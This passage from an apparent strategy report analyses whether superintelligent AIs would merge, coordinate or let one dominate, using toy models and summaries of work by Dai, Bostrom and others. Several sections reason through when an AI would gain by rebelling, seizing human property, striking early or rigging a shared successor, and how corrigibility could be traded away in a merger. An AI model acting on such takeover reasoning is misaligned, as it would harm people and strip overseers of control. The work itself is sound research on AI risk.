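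The paper introduces a unipolar outcome as a future shaped by a single superintelligence. That description would include a merged successor, but the paper's model counts any peaceful outcome as multipolar. Anyone who quotes its conclusion about bargaining as evidence against a singleton should first check whether that singleton could have come about by agreement.

Whether AIs can make deals also changes the effect of secrecy. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend keeping each AI unsure of its rivals' abilities and of its own position in the race, since an AI that might be behind has more reason to defend than to attack. They acknowledge that this seems to contradict a common view in political science that accurate information about strength helps prevent wars. They reply that it does so by helping the parties reach a bargain, which they assume the AIs can't do.

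Publishing how strong every AI is would therefore help the AIs agree on the terms of a treaty or a merger if they can make binding commitments, but if they can't, the leader would learn that it is safe to attack.

### Economies of scale

AIs could also consolidate without combining anyone's goals. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, starts from the fact that companies grow to a certain size and then stop:

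1. In many industries, bigger companies are more efficient, because they can spread fixed costs over more sales or because a network is more useful when more people are on it.
2. Companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people.
3. Much of this cost arises because people want different things.
4. Copies of one AGI, or AGIs that all try to do what one person wants, would not have this problem.
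5. Companies and countries run by such AGIs could therefore grow much larger.

Dai couldn't see why, from the standpoint of efficiency alone, it wouldn't be best for copies of one AGI to control the entire economy.

One of the gains he had in mind comes from joining monopolies in different industries. Suppose one AI is the only maker of turbines, which cost it 2 each, and another is the only builder of power stations, each of which needs one turbine and nothing else. At a price of *p*, customers buy 10 − *p* stations. The turbine AI does best by charging 6 for a turbine, and the builder then does best by charging 8 for a station. They sell two stations, for a combined profit of 12. A single owner of both would charge 6 for a station, sell four and make a profit of 16. Customers also gain, because they get more stations at a lower price.

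Copies with the same goals could also exchange information honestly. A seller wants to know how much a buyer is willing to pay, but the buyer has a reason to understate it, so some sales that would benefit both never happen. If the buyer and seller were copies of one AGI and cared about the same result, the seller could ask and get an honest answer.

But some coordination difficulties have nothing to do with conflicting goals. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Dai's post, recalled that his difficulty in large companies was that the company's plan was too large and complex to understand easily, not that he wanted something different from the company. Copies of an AGI might also find it hard to pass a plan to every part of a huge organisation.

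Suppose each worker adds 100 to a company's output, and each pair of workers reduces it by 2 through meetings and misunderstandings. The number of pairs increases faster than the number of workers, from 45 pairs among ten workers to 4,950 among a hundred, so output peaks at about 50 workers. If AGI cuts the loss per pair by 90 per cent, the best size rises to about 500, which is a large change but still far smaller than the whole economy. The calculation would favour a singleton only if the remaining losses were tiny or the advantages of size kept growing.

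Dai replied that a giant company could avoid most of these costs by running its divisions almost as separate companies, with the head office intervening only when it saw a gain from coordinating them, for example by making one division sell to another at cost. Shah worried that the company would lose the test that competition provides. Dai answered that it could keep separate accounts and close divisions that lost money, but Shah pointed out that if each division were the only supplier in its field, the company might have no alternative to a bad one. The exchange left Shah more convinced that conflicting interests cause most of the waste in companies, but Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had said that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly.

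This argument supports an outcome closer to dominance than to merger. If a company run by copies of the power-station AI outcompetes one run by the wetland AI, the winning company has no reason to give wetlands any weight. The losing AI may be shut down or kept as a supplier, but nobody builds a successor that cares about both sets of goals. The argument also works for AGIs without explicit utility functions, which Dai presents as an advantage over the route to coordination in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*.

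A company that owns most of an economy isn't dominant if a government can break it up. Shah expected existing laws to keep companies from gaining too much power, and thought the argument applied more to governments. Dai suggested that competition law might not stop monopolies in different industries from merging, since they don't compete with each other. Shah guessed that the spirit of the law would apply, though neither of them claimed to know the law well.

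Dai thought some countries might put all their productive resources under one AGI, perhaps one that served a supreme leader, and so outcompete countries that refused to. Shah asked what countries compete for in peacetime, because an inefficient company goes bankrupt but an inefficient country usually survives. Dai replied that the slower countries would fall further behind in resources and bargaining power, even if nobody attacked them. He also expected military rivalry, the desire for prestige and domestic politics to push countries towards centralisation long before they competed over outer space.

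Dai recognised that people had made a similar prediction before. When the Soviet Union's planned economy looked as if it might overtake Western economies, many people in the West supported central planning. He called this a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future. Even if he's right this time, economies of scale could leave a few enormous national blocs. A single power would then emerge only if one bloc outgrew the others so far that they couldn't resist it, or if the blocs agreed to unite.

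### Coordination as a service

AI might also make it easier for parties to cooperate without a common owner. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes tools that human groups might use in the near future. In automated negotiation, AI systems would bargain for each party through a neutral system that all the parties trust. AI adjudicators would settle disputes quickly and cheaply, and anyone could verify their neutrality.

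If two AIs could buy the same services, they would have less reason to merge or to buy each other out. Coase argued that companies exist because hiring employees can be cheaper than negotiating a new contract for every task, so cheaper contracts should lead to smaller companies.

Whether AI leads companies to do more work themselves or buy more from outside depends on which cost falls further. Suppose a task costs 30 to organise inside a company and 40 to buy from outside, so the company does it itself. If AI cuts the inside cost to 15 and the outside cost to 10, the company will buy from outside. The September 2026 essay on individuality makes a similar point about minds. Better communication makes it easier for a large mind to absorb abilities, but also easier to trade for them, and the essay leaves open which effect will be stronger.

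Cheap services for making deals therefore favour tight coordination over merger. They could still lead to dominance if everyone came to depend on one arbitration system that they could not overrule.

### Gradual progress in coordination

In a forum discussion, a critic of takeover scenarios argued that AIs won't suddenly unite against humanity:

1. AIs' ability to coordinate will improve gradually.
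2. Power will therefore become concentrated gradually, and people will be able to notice this and stop it.
3. People will hand over control of the world when AIs coordinate only modestly better than humans do.
4. A perfectly united coalition of AIs is therefore not a problem that people have to solve while they are still in charge.

The critic added that wealth, national power and company revenue are all unequally distributed, but one person, country or company rarely holds more than about 80 per cent of the total. Another participant suggested comparing the power of different biological species, where one dominant holder is not unusual. Neither comparison is much help with merger or tight coordination, because we can't tell from each holder's share which holders act together.

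One reply to the main argument was that gradual improvement can still end in unity. If a coalition's share of world power started at 5 per cent and grew by a fifth every year, it would pass half after 13 years without a sudden jump. The critic's argument is about how quickly AIs will unite and who will be in charge when they do, but it doesn't show that they will stay separate.

It is also doubtful that gradual growth in ability would lead to gradual concentration. Suppose a hundred AIs would each gain 10 units of resources by merging, but each would have to use 12 units to check the successor. If the amount needed for checking falls by 1 unit a year, none of them has a reason to merge for two years, and all of them do in the third. In reality, some AIs would need more resources for checking than others, so the mergers would be more spread out. But someone who watched only for mergers would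 still get little warning, and would do better to measure how well AIs can verify each other.

People may also notice a danger and fail to act. A commenter cited climate change and ransomware as harms that have been obvious for years but that nobody has stopped. The critic's second premise therefore holds only if institutions work and warning signs are visible.

The critic put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10 per cent, and thought it might be significantly more likely in the very long run. Someone who agreed could still accept Bostrom's singleton hypothesis, which has no deadline and doesn't require violence.

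### Law and trade instead of war

The same critic argued that even an AI able to take over the world probably wouldn't want to. War destroys resources and might end in defeat. If people are weak enough for an AI to beat easily, they pose little threat to it, so it gains little by beating them. It could instead trade within a legal system, get very rich and buy what it wants.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* makes a related case for giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. These rights would let people and AIs make many small deals over a long period, which together would be worth far more than a war. The paper is about peace between humans and AIs, but such deals would also help keep the peace between two AIs. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each would lose future gains by cheating and would gain little from any single betrayal.

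The argument is weaker when there is a lot to win. Suppose an AI cares only about its share of all reachable resources and has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 1 per cent of them. Its expected share from fighting is then about 89 per cent, so it would rather fight than accept a legal order that gives it 20 per cent. One commenter suggested that the damage from a war on Earth might be negligible to an AI that could build structures around whole stars. Even a 50-year delay for rebuilding might not matter to it.

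A legal order could avoid this war by giving the AI about as much as it could win by force. But that could mean transferring most of the world's wealth and power within a few years, and nobody knows how to do that peacefully. Another commenter imagined AIs that could legally own property but not vote, and that came to own more than 95 per cent of all capital. Governments would be tempted to tax most of it away or confiscate it. If the AIs expected this and thought their advantage was temporary, they would have a reason to strike early.

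Even if people are too weak to threaten the AI that spared them, they can still create rivals for it as long as they can build new AIs with other goals. An AI that wanted to be safe from future challengers might therefore try to control what people build, even if it traded with them fairly in everything else.

If the argument from law and trade succeeds, it shows only that dominance through conquest is unlikely. Agents who trade and obey a common law while keeping their own goals are at least loosely coordinated. If the law covers the whole world, and its enforcers can prevent any member from overturning it, the legal order has the two powers that Bostrom requires of a singleton. One company or country could also buy up nearly everything through peaceful trade, if economies of scale are as strong as Dai expects.

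### Selection and niches

Competition among a very large number of AIs might remove all but one design, or it might preserve many. The essay on individuality begins with a model in which every design has a fixed score and the number of AIs with that design is proportional to

*e*^(β × score),

where *e* is about 2.718 and β is the strength of selection. If one design scores 10 and another 9, the better one is about 2.7 times as common when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as common when β is 10. As β grows without limit, only the best design survives, unless several are tied for first place.

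Nature is extremely competitive yet contains millions of species, partly because a design's score depends on what else is in the population. A very successful predator reduces the number of its prey, and the surviving prey evolve defences against it. Suppose general-purpose AIs get in one another's way as they become common, so that their score is 10 − 8*g*, where *g* is their share of the population. Specialists in a neglected field always score 4. When general-purpose AIs make up 75 per cent of the population, both kinds score 4. If their share rises above that, the specialists do better and the population moves back. Stronger selection restores the mixture faster, so it protects this kind of diversity.

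According to the essay, this protection disappears if greater intelligence improves an AI's score no matter what the rest of the population is like. The most intelligent AI then wins in every niche. Humans can't outrun a tiger or outswim a dolphin, but they can build cars and submarines. Similarly, a more intelligent AI might be able to copy any strategy that a less intelligent one uses, and have others of its own.

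This condition is very demanding. Even at very high levels of intelligence, extra intelligence has to be worth the computers and energy it requires. A general intelligence also has to match every specialist at the specialist's own work. Some strategies also depend on the position of whoever uses them. Someone could copy everything a president does, but people would still obey only the president. Similarly, a less intelligent AI that already controlled a country's power grid might keep an advantage that a more intelligent rival couldn't copy.

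The essay's author earlier predicted that specialisation would become more important in AI, and now thinks that the success of large general models has convincingly refuted this. Their success is some evidence that one kind of system can fill many niches. It is weaker evidence for a single power, since several rival companies each have a general model.

Even if the most intelligent AI won everywhere, the world might look very diverse, because the winner could fill every niche with its own specialists, as the essay's supermind does. In this report's terms, that would be dominance followed by absorption. It would be a merger only if the defeated AIs had negotiated some weight for their own goals before joining.

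Selection among designs doesn't determine how many powers there will be. Even if one design wins, its copies could have different owners and work against one another. One owner could also control AIs of many different designs. The selection argument supports a singleton only if we also assume that the winning AIs share their goals or obey the same controller.

### Deals between unequal AIs

The argument for merger assumes that both sides can verify what they are building. In a forum reply to *AI 2027*, Gatlen doubts that two AIs could do this if one was much more capable than the other. If the stronger American AI in the story secretly designed the common successor to serve only itself, its Chinese rival might not be able to tell.

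Gatlen compares this to the market for used cars, where buyers who can't recognise a bad car offer less for all of them. Suppose the resources at stake are worth 100, and the weaker AI would expect 10 from a war and the stronger AI 40. The weaker AI gets its promised share *s* if the successor is honest and nothing if the successor is rigged. If it thinks the successor is honest with probability *p*, it accepts only when *p* × *s* is at least 10. The stronger AI won't offer more than 60, because it would expect 40 from fighting. So if *p* is below one in six, no deal is acceptable to both. Even a generous offer might not reassure the weaker AI, since an AI that plans to cheat can promise anything.

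The two AIs would also need a way to extract their goals from the rest of their networks. Gatlen guesses there is a 90 per cent chance that doing this accurately for the stronger AI would take more than a year. In that time, their human overseers might become suspicious or a third AI might overtake them both. Gatlen thinks the weaker AI would still have some leverage, since it might persuade its government to threaten or bomb its rival's data centres. He gives it about a 70 per cent chance of having enough leverage to make a deal worthwhile if negotiating itself had no drawbacks. Gatlen describes all these figures as intuitions.

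An AI that can't reliably give a successor its own goals will also have trouble giving one a compromise between its goals and another AI's. Gatlen thinks the leading AI in the story might delay building its next version because that version might have different goals. This difficulty would make a merger less likely, but it would also make dominance less likely, because the delay would give rivals time to catch up.

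Gatlen suggests that the AIs might prefer a lottery to war. Suppose a war has a 50 per cent chance of destroying both, a 40 per cent chance of leaving the stronger AI in control and a 10 per cent chance of leaving the weaker one in control. They could agree to delete one of the two at random, giving the stronger AI an 80 per cent chance of surviving and the weaker one a 20 per cent chance. Each would double its chance of winning. Both would prefer any lottery that gave the stronger AI between a 40 and a 90 per cent chance.

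The lottery doesn't require the two AIs to combine their goals or trust a new design. But they would still have to make sure that the loser really was deleted and that neither could use the procedure to strike early. Gatlen sees no stronger third party that could enforce the result.

If the lottery did work, a voluntary bargain would leave one of the original AIs in sole control with its goals unchanged. This outcome differs from both the merger that Dai expects from bargaining and the multipolar outcome that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect. The *m* in the formula for two AIs above would have to include such lotteries as well as mergers.

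If the AIs can't make a deal, they may fight rather than remain separate. In Gatlen's example, a fight has a 50% chance of leaving one AI in control and a 50% chance of destroying both. The objection therefore weakens the case for merger much more than the case for a singleton. It would favour a lasting multipolar world only if both AIs could defend themselves well enough to make fighting pointless.

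### What different observations would favour

The table shows how several possible discoveries about AI would change the likelihood of each outcome, if nothing else changed. The entries are judgements based on the arguments above. In every row, the discovery makes one outcome more likely and another less likely.

| Observation | Merger | Tight coordination | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs can cheaply verify a new AI while building it | Raises | Lowers, since a treaty has lasting costs | Lowers between the parties, but may raise it over outsiders |
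| AIs can cheaply inspect each other for as long as they like | Lowers | Raises | Lowers |
| Leads between rival AIs grow longer | Lowers | Lowers | Raises |
| Defence becomes stronger than attack | Unclear | Raises | Lowers |
| Separate AIs turn out to have similar goals | Unclear | Raises | Lowers among them, but may raise it over outsiders |
| Good decisions depend heavily on local knowledge | Lowers | Raises | Lowers, unless the ruler can delegate safely |
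| Greater intelligence wins in every niche | Lowers | Lowers | Raises |

Verification has two rows because a merger and a treaty need different kinds of verification. A method that works only on an AI under construction would help two AIs build a successor, but it wouldn't show them what an old rival was secretly doing. A cheap way to monitor data centres would help them keep a treaty and would remove one of their reasons to merge. If we learn that AIs can verify each other, we can't tell which outcome this favours until we know exactly what they can verify.

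A longer lead makes merger less likely because the leader needs the deal less and the laggard is less able to check it. The lag-attack-defence model also predicts that a longer lead makes a successful attack more likely. But a long lead matters much less if defence is very strong.

Strong defence could make merger more or less likely. An AI that nobody can attack does not need to join a larger agent for protection, and it can refuse bad terms. But it can also negotiate safely and take its time checking a successor, and it could still benefit from cooperation in the ordinary ways.

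AIs with similar goals each give up less by merging, but they also have less need to merge, because they may cooperate well without any formal arrangement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that AIs that differ may have more opportunities for profitable trade, and that a single attacker would find it harder to disable all of them. Very similar AIs might therefore cooperate easily and still be vulnerable to one outsider that found a flaw they all shared.

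Local knowledge is a reason to make decisions locally, and the reason gets stronger with distance. A signal takes more than a quarter of an hour to cross the Earth's orbit, so a mind spread that widely couldn't wait for its centre to approve every choice. But it could leave those choices to copies that shared its goals. Local knowledge is therefore a strong argument against merger and dominance only if the copies' goals change as they learn about their surroundings, or if no central power can check how they use what they learn.

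## What each outcome would mean for human safety and influence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans would probably be safer with many superintelligent AIs than with one. In their thought experiment, each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that it shares humanity's values. If a single AI defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is aligned. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned and will advocate for humanity. Humans might then survive even though most AIs don't share their values, much as small states gain influence by joining coalitions.

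If each AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, people can count on about a tenth being aligned only when there are many AIs. If each AI's alignment is independent of the others', the chance that none is aligned is about 1 in 38,000 with a hundred AIs, but 35 per cent with ten. If every developer uses the same alignment method and it fails, a hundred AIs may be no safer than one. A more varied population would be harder for one attacker to disable, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein admit that it might also be harder to align.

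### Ten AIs, one of them aligned

The outcome for humans also depends on how the surviving AIs deal with one another. Suppose there are ten equally strong AIs and exactly one is aligned. If one of them comes to dominate the others by luck, there is a 10 per cent chance that the aligned AI controls everything and a 90 per cent chance that it controls nothing.

Now suppose all ten merge, with equal weights, and each AI's utility is the logarithm of the resources devoted to its goals. Giving slightly more resources to a goal with weight *w* and resources *x* then adds weighted utility at a rate of *w*/*x*. The merged agent does best when this rate is the same for every goal, so it divides the resources in proportion to the weights. The aligned goals therefore get 10 per cent for certain.

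If utilities are instead linear, so that each unit of resources is worth as much as the last, the aligned goals have no definite share. With equal weights, the merged agent could give those goals all of the resources or none, as in the example of the two AIs that divided 100 units of electricity.

The merged agent could also favour the aligned goals. Suppose the other nine AIs have utilities linear in their share of resources, but the aligned AI's utility is the square root of its share, because the first resources matter most to people. Each utility runs from 0 with no resources to 1 with all of them. The merged agent would then give the aligned goals the share *x* that maximises √*x* + (1 − *x*), which is a quarter. The other nine would foresee this and might insist on a smaller weight for the aligned goals. Halving that weight would cut the share to a sixteenth.

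Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible across the galaxy might not care whether they get a guaranteed tenth of the resources in space or a one-in-ten chance of all of them. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive and live well on Earth should strongly prefer the guaranteed tenth, since a tiny fraction of those resources would be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest giving AIs a similar attitude by building them with bounded utility functions, which can't rise above some limit, so that defeating everyone else would be worth less to them.

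If the ten AIs form a coalition and stay separate, the aligned AI might begin with 10 of the 100 units of resources. The other nine could exclude it and split its 10 units, gaining about 1.1 each. They won't profit if they would lose more than 10 units in the fight or in trade. They may also worry that eight of them will then exclude the ninth, as in the majority game. But if humans own another 20 units that only the aligned AI defends, the nine have 30 units to gain, and deterring them would take a much greater threat.

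The aligned AI might also have more influence than its strength suggests. If decisions need six votes out of ten and the other AIs are split five to four, its vote decides the matter. This works only if the others need its vote and would accept the result.

Humans have the most room to change their minds in the coalition, because their AI can still renegotiate for them. A merged agent may serve human interests generously according to the weights and values it began with, but no aligned AI remains to take instructions. If its founders misunderstood what people wanted, people can correct the mistake only if the founders agreed beforehand to allow this.

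### When several AIs would be more dangerous

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humans could become civilian casualties in a long war between AIs, even if many of the AIs were aligned. Suppose a world of rival AIs has a 2 per cent chance each year of a war that kills everyone. Humanity's chance of surviving 114 years would then be below 10 per cent. Over that period, a single AI with a 10 per cent chance of being aligned would be safer, provided that an aligned AI kept people safe once it had won.

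Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that such a gamble could be the safer choice if persistent conflict is likely enough, though they think it probably isn't. Tight coordination could give humans AIs that advocate for them without those AIs going to war with one another. A world where several AIs can't defeat one another and can't agree on anything would also count as multipolar, but people might prefer almost any stable singleton to it.

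Having more AI projects would make a multipolar outcome more likely by shortening any one project's lead, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that it would also make it harder for humanity to decide not to build power-seeking AIs, or to detect and disable them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more confident about measures that help either way. Software that automatically finds and fixes security flaws would protect AIs from each other and make it harder for an AI to disempower people. Limiting every project's resources would also slow AI research and give people more time to coordinate.

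### AIs with slightly wrong values

In the thought experiment, an AI either shares humanity's values or doesn't, but it's also possible that all the AIs come close and none is exactly right. According to the value fragility thesis, a world that a very powerful agent has optimised for one set of values may be nearly worthless by the standards of a slightly different set. One essay gives the example of AIs that try to be helpful, harmless and honest, but have slightly distorted concepts of each. They might behave much like AIs with the right concepts in ordinary situations, but extreme optimisation could make the difference enormous.

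The essay's author hasn't found a strong argument that a balance of power would make this less dangerous if no AI had exactly the right values. More AIs mean a better chance that one has your exact values, but that chance could still be tiny. Rivals might keep each other from pursuing their goals to the extreme, although an agent with rivals can still do the most extreme thing open to it. If the AIs divided up the universe, the result might be separate regions full of paperclips, staples and thumbtacks, which would be no better for people than paperclips everywhere.

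The author also considers the possibility that agents with different values create something healthier by interacting than by each ruling its own territory. For example, suppose a good world needs five ingredients, such as freedom, friendship and variety, all in the same place. Humans judge a world by how much it has of its scarcest ingredient. Five AIs judge worlds in the same way, except that each leaves out a different ingredient. They have 100 units of resources.

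| What happens | Value to each AI | Value to humans |
|---|---|---|
| One AI dominates | 25 to the winner, 0 to the rest | 0 |
| The AIs divide the territory equally | 5 | 0 |
| The AIs merge with equal weights | 20 by each founder's standard | 20 |
| The AIs stay separate but build one world together | 20 | 20 |

If one AI dominates, it spends 25 units on each of its four ingredients and leaves out the fifth. If the AIs divide the territory, each has 20 units and spends 5 on each of its four ingredients, so every region lacks something that humans need. If they merge or agree on a joint plan, they include all five ingredients, because four of the five AIs care about each one. Each AI prefers this shared world to its own small region.

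Cooperation can therefore correct mistakes that differ between AIs, whether or not the AIs merge. It can't help if every AI is missing the same ingredient, which is a realistic danger if they all learned from similar data. It also doesn't help much if the mistakes are extra goals that the AIs shouldn't have. For example, if each founder of a merged agent wanted a different kind of office supply, the agent might spend most of its resources making them.

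Fragile values also affect whether AIs attack people. If a future run by humans is nearly worthless to an AI, it has little to lose by rebelling. But if it needs allies to succeed, it has to share the gains. Suppose an AI has a 20 per cent chance of taking over alone and gaining 100. With nine allies, the chance rises to 60 per cent, but its share falls to 10. Counting failure as worth zero, the expected value to the AI is 20 if it acts alone and 6 if it acts with allies. If peace is worth 10 to it, it would rebel alone but not with allies.

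### Laws that AIs need among themselves

Humans might not need AIs to share their values if the AIs obeyed laws that protected human property. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) compared humans in a world of far more capable AIs to people choosing a country to retire to. Retirees want affordable goods and protection from theft. They don't have to sell their skills, and they hardly care what values the locals hold. If the AIs kept the peace among themselves with the same law they applied to humans, people could live comfortably off their property. Hanson thought that in a rich enough world even a modest "retirement income" would buy a good life.

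People can also check more easily whether an AI obeys a rule than whether it shares their values. One response to Hanson compares this to regulating companies. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a firm gives its staff proper toilet breaks, but could hardly work out whether its break policy is the best one by everybody's values. The response adds that values matter most if the first AI is so powerful that only its programmer has any say, while rules matter more if the rest of humanity still has power. The second case fits a coordinated world much better than one dominated by a single AI.

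In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai replied to Hanson that if AIs can merge their utility functions, they won't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans can't rely on those laws for protection. Dai concluded that working to preserve human legal institutions for this purpose would probably be futile. He also thought that humanity would lose most of what it could have achieved in space even if many people survived "in retirement". One commenter was more hesitant, because most technologies haven't disrupted the long trends in how people resolve conflicts.

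Dai's reply depends on a merger that includes all the powerful AIs. If they only coordinate, they will still have separate goals and will need some way to settle disputes, but it doesn't have to include humans. According to *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, two AIs could respect each other's property while taking everything that belongs to people. Similarly, we don't expect a farmer who takes eggs from his own hens to rob his neighbours. AIs might also inspect each other's minds or jointly build an AI that they both trust, whereas humans couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

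The supplement also imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and the power to make all the important decisions. We can't predict when the human residents would take over, but we can be fairly sure that the mice wouldn't keep control. Similarly, a forum commenter pointed out that European powers fought each other constantly and still divided much of the world among themselves. A nation they were colonising could not count on being protected by the rules they used with one another.

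In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive defends a version of Hanson's argument. The rest of the United States could seize Alaska's wealth, roughly a trillion dollars, by changing the constitution and winning a civil war. He argues that it holds back mainly because nobody else's property would then feel safe, and people would stop working and investing. AIs that robbed humans would likewise each have to worry about being robbed next.

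This fear would protect a small human share of property much better than ownership of most of the Earth, which is the case the mouse city resembles. Suppose all property is worth 100 and humans own 5 of it. If the AIs take that 5 and the loss of trust reduces the value of everything by a fraction *f*, they have 100(1 − *f*) instead of 95, so they gain only if *f* is below 5 per cent. If humans own 50, the AIs gain whenever *f* is below 50 per cent.

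The loss of trust may also be small if the AIs can clearly separate themselves from humans. Guive recognises that they might reserve property rights for AIs, or for anyone with superhuman ability to coordinate. His main answer is that AIs will probably enter the economy gradually and unevenly, alongside people and organisations of many skill levels. Amazon is far better at organising than a beach ice cream seller, but it doesn't rob him. Giving AIs rights would also make "AIs against humans" a less obvious division. Guive accepts that his argument fails if one AI can take over by itself or if AIs have no trouble coordinating.

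People could also protect themselves by dealing with AIs directly. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that existing law leaves humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering the other. To avoid this, they propose giving AIs contract and property rights. These rights could work even with a single merged AI, as long as it wanted something from humans and couldn't simply take it. Guive criticises the proposal for assuming that AIs will want to buy human labour. His own argument depends instead on there being several AIs that worry about each other.

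### An off switch as an obstacle to merging

Safety researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people shut it down or change how it works. Dai warned in a 2019 post that a corrigible AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that isn't corrigible, or that answers to different people. If merging is a large competitive advantage, corrigible AIs might lose to those that aren't.

Suppose a corrigible, aligned AI wants to merge with a power-station AI that obeys nobody. If people can shut down the successor, the power-station AI's goals will depend on their permission. If they can't, the aligned AI has given away the human control it was supposed to preserve. And if nine incorrigible AIs merge without the aligned AI, people may feel pressure to remove its off switch so that it can join.

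However, an off switch makes a merger less attractive to the other side, but not necessarily unacceptable. Suppose the power-station AI values staying separate at 40, and values a merger at 50 if humans leave the successor running and at 0 if they shut it down. It should agree to merge if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is below 20 per cent. People could lower that chance by limiting the switch, for example by making it usable only if the successor tries to harm them.

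To merge, two corrigible AIs that answer to rival companies would have to combine the companies' powers over them as well as their own goals. If either company could stop the successor, each could threaten to do so unless the other made concessions. If stopping it required both companies to agree, neither could correct a dangerous mistake on its own. The companies might prefer to give a neutral committee the power to stop the successor, but they would have to decide who sits on it.

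The problem is milder if the AIs only make a treaty. A corrigible AI can promise to leave a valley alone and still have an off switch. The other side worries that people will reprogram it to break the promise, just as a new government may withdraw from its predecessor's treaties. The people who control the AI could also sign the treaty and leave a deposit with a third party, which would cost them something but let them keep control.

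If a corrigible AI dominates all others, it can keep its off switch without anyone else's agreement. But whoever controls the switch then controls the world, so a small group could use it to seize power. For the switch to serve humanity as a whole, it needs safeguards against misuse by the few people who can reach it.

### Bostrom's advantages and dangers

Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. He lists problems a good one could solve and ways one could go wrong. The table sorts his points by whether they require shared goals, a single power or permanence. This sorting is an interpretation, since Bostrom discusses singletons in general.

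| Bostrom's point | Shared goals | A single power | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can prevent arms races | Not required | Required, unless a treaty has a reliable enforcer | Required as long as anyone could rearm |
| It can prevent a race that uses up the resources of space | Not required | Required wherever settlers can go | Required while unclaimed resources remain |
| It can stop one group from taking everything | Not required | Required before any group gets too far ahead | Required while a group could get ahead |
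| It can steer evolution away from terrible results | Required in part, to decide what to favour | Required | Required, since selection takes generations |
| If it goes bad, all of civilisation does | Makes it worse, if nobody inside disagrees | Required | Makes the damage last |
| It has no outside rivals to overtake it or inspire reform | Makes it worse, if there is no variety inside | Required | Makes the damage last |
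| It may add layers of bureaucracy | Reduces the cost | Often the cause | Not required |
| Creating it by force may be costly | Not required | The usual aim of using force | Not required |

Very few items on the list require a merger. Two AIs with opposed goals could prevent an arms race for as long as they accepted inspections, and they could agree on how to settle space. Shared goals would make the agreement easier to enforce but would remove the internal critics who might notice a mistake. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies and regional variety for this reason.

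His concern about inequality depends on how the singleton comes about. A country or small group with a decisive lead might take most of the world's resources and become a singleton itself. A singleton created before anyone gained that lead could share the benefits more fairly. Although one power ends up at the top in both cases, preventing extreme inequality is a reason for an early agreement and against conquest.

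A world of many states limits some failures. If one state adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake it or intervene, and its people may emigrate or copy reforms from abroad. Under a bad singleton, these remedies disappear because nobody can resist the central power or leave its territory. A coalition that members were truly free to leave would keep most of these remedies, but it would also be less able to stop a member from leaving to build forbidden weapons.

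If a singleton could suppress every challenge forever, as Bostrom thinks possible, a good one could protect people from every later attempt at conquest, but people could never overthrow a bad one. A temporary arrangement, such as an arms treaty that lapses after 20 years unless its members renew it, would limit the damage if its terms were bad, but each member would have a reason to prepare to rearm as the expiry date approached.

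### The case for centralising AI

Some people favour a single centre because they think the alternatives are more dangerous. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* summarises their reasons. If many groups have AI that can help design pathogens or carry out cyberattacks, any of them might cause a catastrophe. AIs might also keep trying to take over, and society could get stuck in situations that nobody likes and nobody can change alone.

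The risk that someone will release a deadly pathogen grows with the number of groups able to do it. If each group has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of releasing one, and the chances are independent, the annual risk is about 1 per cent with ten groups and 63 per cent with a thousand. This is a strong reason to limit who can make such weapons. States could do that by jointly controlling laboratories and computers, without merging or submitting to one country. They would, however, need power over everyone who might make the weapons.

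Others want the United States to use its present lead to secure Enlightenment values around the world before China catches up. This plan requires dominance, which must be permanent if later powers are not to undo the result. The post lists "value lock-in" among the dangers of a single centre because a central power could impose, just as permanently, values that much of humanity rejects. Supporters of the plan trust the people who would choose the values and expect those values to need little correction.

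The post also gives practical reasons to fear a single centre. Ruthless people would compete to control it, and attackers would have one obvious target. One organisation would probably test its AIs less thoroughly than many independent groups would, so an AI might deceive it more easily. These dangers come mostly from putting control in one place, and several countries could reduce them by running separate laboratories and checking each other's work under a common treaty.

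The attempt to centralise could also start the war it was meant to prevent. Several countries already have weapons that could destroy civilisation, and according to the post, they might strike first if they believed one project was about to take over. A country that expects a share of control has less reason to attack than one that expects to lose everything. But negotiating that share takes time, and a project only a few months ahead may lose its lead before the talks end.
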